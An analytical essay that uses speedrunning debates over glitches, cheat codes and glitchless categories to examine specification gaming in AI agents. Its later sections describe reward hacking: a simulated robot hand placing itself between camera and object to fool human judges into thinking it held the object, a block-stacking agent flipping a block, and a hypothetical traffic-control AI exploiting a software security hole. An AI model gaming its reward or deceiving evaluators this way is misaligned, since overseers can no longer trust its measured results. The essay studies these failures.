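In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals. On move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, although Go players learn from an early age to play that move only on the third or fourth line. In the accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected, David Silver, who was at the match with the DeepMind team, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, writes that he and his colleagues spent the next hour or two unsure what the program was planning. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now consider the move reasonable.

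A simulated humanoid also surprised Batra and colleagues, who wanted to find as many different gaits as possible and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a value of zero was impossible, since a walker has to put its feet down. In the standard task, the humanoid has to walk forward as fast as possible, and the program ends the attempt if its torso drops below a set height. This rule saves computing time and makes learning easier, because a robot that walks well, falls and then thrashes on the floor would otherwise get little credit for its good steps. When the researchers removed the rule to see what the search would find, the agent immediately fell over and learned to glide along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

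Both results contradicted what experts believed, and both did what the program rewarded. One way to separate them from box surfing is to ask whether the behaviour would work outside the program. Move 37 works just as well on a wooden board, because the rules of Go completely define a legal move. A person can shuffle across a floor sitting down, so hip gliding doesn't obviously violate real physics, though it may depend on how the simulator handles friction under the hips. Dharna and colleagues group it with exploits of physics-engine bugs, but they don't identify a bug. Box surfing fails the test because nobody can drag a box while standing on it.

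Applying this test takes more than watching a video. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, and attributes this to a simulator bug. On video, the robot would look much like the hip-gliding humanoid.

The test also doesn't show whether a behaviour is a fair way to do the task. Speedrunners have argued about fairness for years, and several scholars have looked for a principle to settle the argument.

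### Code as physics

Hemmingsen (2020) argues in *Code is Law* that using glitches in a speedrun isn't cheating, though many first-time viewers think it is. Speedrunners have invented their own game, and they use the designers' software as the place to play it. The code determines what is possible there, as gravity does for a high jumper, but it doesn't determine what is allowed. If a player can get through a wall at a certain spot, the wall is passable there, whatever the programmers wanted. Similarly, a reader who skips around in a book breaks no rule, even if the author expected the chapters to be read in order.

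Hemmingsen compares glitches to the Fosbury flop, the backward high jump technique that Dick Fosbury introduced. It worked better than the older styles, and anyone who wants to compete now has to use it. Fosbury followed the rules and used the same laws of physics as everyone else, but in a way other jumpers had not thought of.

The games researcher James Newman likens rocket jumping to taking performance-enhancing drugs. Players discovered this technique in the shooting game Quake (1996), where they use an explosion to throw themselves to places they otherwise couldn't reach. He also likens skipping parts of a game to missing out half of a race. Hemmingsen replies that glitches only seem worse than the Fosbury flop because their effects are so large. Real physics is complete and consistent, so a new sporting technique brings a modest gain, and no rugby player will ever find a way to walk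 through an opponent. Game physics is only good enough for players who behave as expected, and anyone who does something else may get extreme results.

This answers the comparison with drugs well, since a drug changes the athlete, while a rocket jump changes neither the player nor the program. It is less convincing about shortcuts. A marathon runner who cuts across a park also obeys the laws of physics, but is disqualified for leaving the course. Treating code as physics shows that the code allows glitches, but players still have to decide whether the rules of their race should allow them.

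Hemmingsen still counts four things as cheating. Players may not modify the hardware, for example by using a controller that presses buttons automatically or by tilting the cartridge to make the game malfunction. They also may not change the code or present spliced recordings as one run. These three bans fit the comparison with sport well. The fourth, on cheat codes, is harder to explain. Cheat codes, which are secret inputs that let a player skip levels or gain powers, are part of the original program. Speedrunners forbid players from restoring their health in Grand Theft Auto IV by entering a number on the character's phone, yet they allow a glitch that makes the hero of The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time practically invincible.

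To explain this, Hemmingsen argues that speedrunners value subversion most, then the community's shared knowledge of the code, then skill. Subversion means playing against the designers' intentions or without regard for them. A cheat code isn't subversive because the designers meant people to use it. He ranks knowledge above skill because speedrunners accepted a glitch in Grand Theft Auto: Vice City that jumps to the closing credits, which cut the record from about 53 minutes to 12 but removed most of the skilled play.

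This argument oddly ends with the designers' intentions, which Hemmingsen says do not bind speedrunners. *What is a speedrun?*, an essay from the long-running site Speed Demos Archive, explains the ban on cheat codes without appealing to intentions. A cheat code changes the limits within which everyone is searching, so it creates a different problem. Runners can still choose that problem if it interests them, as they do in Bucky O'Hare by using a code that turns on the hardest difficulty.

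Hemmingsen's standard makes move 37, hip gliding and box surfing all legitimate, since each uses what its world makes possible. That is reasonable in a contest for the best score, but it doesn't help someone who wants the behaviour for another reason. Hemmingsen, however, argues only about speedrunning.

### Finesse and deconstruction

Another way to tell skill from glitch use is to check how much of the game's world a run leaves intact. Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* (2014) distinguishes a game's implicit rules from its explicit ones. An implicit rule is something an ordinary player assumes, such as that Link, the hero of Ocarina of Time, can't pass through doors. An explicit rule is what the code actually does, so no player can break it. The code lets Link slip past the Door of Time with a well-timed sideways hop, so speedrunners who skip three dungeons this way break only an implicit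 rule.

Scully-Blaker calls a run a finesse run if it plays the game roughly as the designer's ideal player would, only far more efficiently. Andrew Gardikis's 2011 run of Super Mario Bros., which took 4 minutes 58 seconds, is one example. It exploited some design oversights, such as the exact areas in which enemies can hurt Mario, but it did not go through the game's walls. A deconstructive run uses glitches to go through walls and skip scripted events. In Super Mario 64, a player is supposed to collect at least 70 of the 120 stars before the final battle. In 2011 the runner FunilaSM64 finished the game in 6 minutes 41 seconds without collecting any.

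Runs of a game can shift from one type to the other while their goal stays the same. Scully-Blaker used Super Mario Bros. to illustrate finesse, but its records now depend on putting Mario inside solid blocks and making a pipe lead to the wrong destination, so the game is now a fairly good example of deconstruction.

Ricksand objects in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* that many common techniques fit neither type. When Link dies in Ocarina of Time, he comes back to life at one of several fixed places, so a player who wants to go there can skip a long walk by letting him die. This is called a deathwarp. In a damage boost, the player lets a bomb explode next to Link in mid-air so that the blast carries him further. An ideal player would presumably not get hurt or die on purpose, so these tricks are not finesse. But the designers meant death and explosions to work this way, so the tricks aren't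 glitches and don't make a run deconstructive. Both use intended mechanics in unplanned ways, like the circuit that OpenAI's agent drove in CoastRunners.

Ricksand also doubts that anyone can say what an average player assumes about a fantasy world. For example, one dungeon in Ocarina of Time is full of solid-looking walls that the player has to walk through.

### Three theories from the philosophy of sport

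Ricksand wants a rule for "glitchless" runs that allows unplanned uses but excludes glitches and cheat codes. He first tries three theories from the philosophy of sport.

Formalism defines a sport by its written rules. If a game's rules are its code, then anything the code permits is legal, including glitches and cheat codes. Formalism also has trouble with cheating in ordinary sport. If playing means following the rules, then someone who cheats isn't playing, and it makes little sense to penalize them.

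Conventionalism also considers players' shared understandings. This describes speedrunning well, since runners can agree to allow deathwarps and ban glitches. Ricksand objects that conventionalism gives no reason for the agreement. If the players change their minds, the same run can be a world record one year and invalid the next, and a conventionalist has no grounds to defend either decision.

Interpretivists look for the purpose behind the rules, such as the skills that a sport is supposed to test. This approach can explain why an invincibility code is wrong in a game about avoiding damage. But most games are best interpreted as not requiring players to hurry, so it could rule out speedrunning altogether. Ricksand tries applying it to one mechanic at a time instead. This rules out the deathwarp, because players are supposed to avoid death in the game.

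Ricksand also considers a comparison with strategic fouls. A losing basketball team may foul on purpose to stop the clock and accept the penalty. A deathwarp is similar because the player expects the game to register the death and wants the result. In The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker, by contrast, a player can let Link's health reach zero and pick up a heart before the game registers his death. Ricksand counts this as cheating because it depends on avoiding detection. The comparison is limited, though, because many unplanned uses carry no penalty. Link can reach some high ledges, for example, by jumping from an unexpected spot.

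A rule that allows only skilled play doesn't work either. In Devil May Cry, an item called Holy Water kills every enemy on the screen and takes no skill to use, so the rule would forbid it in speedruns even though the designers gave it to every player.

### What is true in the game's world

Ricksand's own principle comes from the philosophy of fiction. A glitchless run may use a mechanic if it does not contradict what is true in the fictional world. The run must respect what is physically possible in that world, but it does not have to follow the story. In Hyrule, where Ocarina of Time takes place, explosions push people, so damage boosts are allowed even though no version of the story has Link crossing a chasm that way. Nothing in Hyrule forces him to visit places in a fixed order, so players may skip parts of the game. Cheat codes are not allowed because, in most games, nothing in the story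 suggests that the hero is invincible.

Ricksand admits that some cases remain unclear. Link jumps further if he swings his sword in mid-air, and Ricksand suggests that the sword's weight might carry him forward, though he concedes that this isn't very realistic. A determined fan could also call every glitch in Hyrule magic. Ricksand answers that readers face the same problem with any work of fiction and can usually solve it by adding nothing that the work does not support. The principle would also disqualify many existing runs, which he accepts because he considers the current rules arbitrary and because runners have to redo their runs anyway whenever someone finds a faster trick.

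Travel by saving and reloading seems to be a harder case than these. It moves Link across the map as a deathwarp does, and runners use it all the time, but no event in Hyrule corresponds to a player restarting the console. Ricksand describes the technique as an intended mechanic with an unintended result. He wants to allow such techniques, but it is hard to see how his principle allows this one.

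The principle does separate hip gliding from box surfing. The hide-and-seek world has no story, but it shows people, boxes and ramps, which is enough to rule out box surfing. A humanoid sliding on its hips contradicts nothing. But Ricksand concedes that the principle does not apply to abstract games, and Go is one, so it can't be used to judge move 37, the one case where almost everyone agrees on the answer.

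### How players decide

Players usually settle the question by listing which tricks count as glitches. Speed Demos Archive shows why one general rule is not enough with a sliding-block puzzle, in which the player has to get a red block out of a tray through an exit in the wall. In one version, the programmer has left out a piece of the floor, and the red block can leave through the hole. In a repaired version, the player can slide other blocks out through the exit first, which solves the puzzle one move sooner than the intended solution. The hole is a programming mistake, but the second trick works without one, because nobody thought to write a rule against it. People who want a puzzle without glitches may disagree about whether to ban the second trick.

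*Ocarina of Time* speedrunners have voted on such questions more than once. An early list on ZeldaSpeedRuns' page for the game allowed dying as a way to travel but banned dying on a switch to avoid pushing a block onto it. Any questionable trick not on the list was "probably banned".

The list became hard to apply when the glitch hunter Rosewater found a way to get child Link over a large gate. A bomb throws him off a high platform, and a sword swing carries him the rest of the way. According to Kotaku, this saves four to five minutes and uses no unintended mechanic, but it takes Link somewhere he isn't supposed to be at that age. Makai, a top runner, explained that Japanese players judge both the technique and its result, while Western players judge only the technique. The two sides also disagreed about whether "out of bounds" meant any place Link was never intended to be or any place outside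 the normal map.

The players now have two categories. The rules of Glitchless Any%, which SwordlessLink (2023) reproduces with a tool-assisted run in *Submission #8036*, restrict only the techniques used: "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." A player may leave the map and skip any part of the game as long as they use no banned trick. The other category requires all the main quests and allows fewer techniques. It bans leaving the map because the category is meant to feel like a game without glitches.

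Even the rule about techniques depends on judgement. In Glitchless Any%, Link may skip the proper entrance to one dungeon and enter by touching a loading zone, the invisible surface that makes the game load the next area. SwordlessLink calls the exposed surface "an oversight by the developers". In the first version of the game, Link can attack a boss by dropping a bomb from the room above. The boss starts so far below that the game hasn't yet updated it, so the areas where it can be hit are still at the centre of the coordinate system, within reach of the bomb. The rules ban this technique, although it also relies on an oversight by the developers.

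The lists have also changed over time. The early one banned leaving the map, which Glitchless Any% now allows, and let players open underwater chests while wearing iron boots, which both categories now forbid. Such reversals support Ricksand's complaint that the rules are arbitrary. But the voters claimed only that everyone should follow the same rules so that their times can be compared, and arbitrary rules are good enough for that. Hemmingsen compares glitchless categories to butterfly in swimming, where a record is still impressive even though freestyle is faster.

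The choice of rules can change a run's time far more than superhuman control does. The table lists the best human times that SwordlessLink reported in early 2023 and the times of SwordlessLink's tool-assisted runs, measured the same way.

| Category | Best human run | Tool-assisted run |
|---|---|---|
| Glitchless Any% | 2:12:14 | 1:57:33 |
| Glitchless, all main quests | 3:36:05 | 3:20:30 |

Frame-by-frame control saves about 15 minutes in either category. Moving from the stricter category to the looser one saves a human player 84 minutes, partly because there are fewer quests to complete. Someone who saw only the times could easily mistake a difference in rules for a difference in skill.

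Players who allow every glitch still have to agree on what counts as part of the game. One route through Ocarina of Time needed an input locked in place on an extra controller, and some runners did this with rubber bands. Kotaku reports that the community removed all runs with such modifications from its leaderboards until it could vote. While the community was preparing the vote, someone found a route that didn't need the extra controller.

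According to a Speed Demos Archive essay, a new category makes most sense when banning a trick adds little time but makes the run very different and more challenging. The essay leaves most other cases to each game's community. After players found the credits glitch in Vice City, they kept the 12-minute category that used it and opened another that banned it, so those who had enjoyed the longer run could continue it.

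### Accidents that became features

Designers sometimes adopt an accidental mechanic, making it an intended part of the game without changing how it works. In the fighting game Street Fighter II, the developers did not mean one blow to follow another too quickly for the opponent to respond, but this was possible in a few cases and players learned to do it. According to Speed Demos Archive, these chains, called combos, became the basis of the combo systems in later fighting games. Rocket jumping had a similar history, and the online shooter Team Fortress 2 has a rocket launcher that does no damage and is meant for such jumps.

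Combos were unintended in Street Fighter II and planned in later games, but the same sequence requires the same timing in either. Whether something is a glitch depends on the game's history, not on how much skill it takes. Some glitches take almost no skill once a player knows them, while others require more control than people have, at least for a while. Players once thought only a tool-assisted run could finish Super Mario 64 with no stars, but FunilaSM64 managed it by pausing the game repeatedly to time each input to the right frame.

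A central skill of fighting games began as an unintended mechanic, so the fact that a designer didn't plan an agent's result is not enough reason to dismiss it. A surprising strategy may also involve no glitch. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly by making bets many times larger than the pot. The rules had always allowed such bets, but strong players avoided them as a sign of bad play. According to Noam Brown, who led the project, these bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

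### The designer's purpose

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the same ingenuity can be welcome or unwelcome depending on what the designer wanted. In one example, researchers wanted an agent to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. They place such solutions on a spectrum according to how well the task's specification matched the intended outcome, with the flipped block at one end and AlphaGo's move 37 at the other, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

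Some behaviours are easy to classify as skill or as a glitch. The aim in Go is to win by legal moves, and move 37 served only that aim. The Lego researchers could see at a glance that the red block was not on the blue one. Intermediate cases are harder because a designer may have no view of a behaviour before it appears. Batra and colleagues had not decided whether hip gliding should count as a gait, since they didn't think it could exist.

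Such a case is easier to judge if the observer knows the purpose. The answer can depend on whether the goal is to set a record, measure ability or produce behaviour for use elsewhere, and for the hip-gliding humanoid it is different for each.

Whether a record is valid depends only on the published rules. If the contest is to cross the simulated floor as fast as possible, gliding is as valid as walking, unless a height rule ends the attempt when the humanoid falls over. Simulator errors matter only if the record is meant to be about something outside the simulator, which is why TASVideos excludes tricks that depend on an emulator fault.

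A measure of an ability has to reflect that ability. If researchers use a humanoid's speed to measure how well an algorithm learns to balance on two legs, the speed of a hip-gliding humanoid is useless for this, because it doesn't balance. Krakovna and colleagues write that in benchmarks such as Atari games, using a loophole doesn't matter if the aim is to find out whether an algorithm can learn to score. Batra and colleagues were testing how many different behaviours their algorithm could find, so hip gliding was an excellent result, because the algorithm found a behaviour where the researchers expected none.

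One way to tell whether a high score comes from skill or from a secret is to share the secret with the other players and see whether they catch up. The Vice City glitch gave a huge advantage to whoever knew it first, but the others could learn it and catch up. A human player might collect the same points as the agent in Q\*bert if someone worked out how to trigger the blinking platforms. By contrast, the professionals who played Libratus still lost, even though its developers gave them a record at the end of each day of every hand the program had held, including those it would normally have kept hidden. Go players can copy move 37 too, but they still have to judge when it is good. This test can't identify a glitch that takes great skill to perform.

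Even a human judge can't always measure ability by looking at the result. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched a simulated robot hand from a single angle and judged whether it was holding an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. The researchers corrected this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

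A behaviour meant for use outside the simulator has to work there and do what people need. A humanoid with damaged feet might be able to leave a building by gliding on its hips, if the simulator models friction accurately and the robot's casing can withstand the wear. Tests for simulator error can help check the friction, but even a glide that works perfectly is no use to someone who needs the robot to carry a tray.

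Accurate physics would not remove this last problem. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI system that directs road traffic, whose designers assumed that the road network's software has no security holes. If the real software has one, a capable agent might find and exploit it. The exploit would work outside the simulator, but the designers still wouldn't want it.
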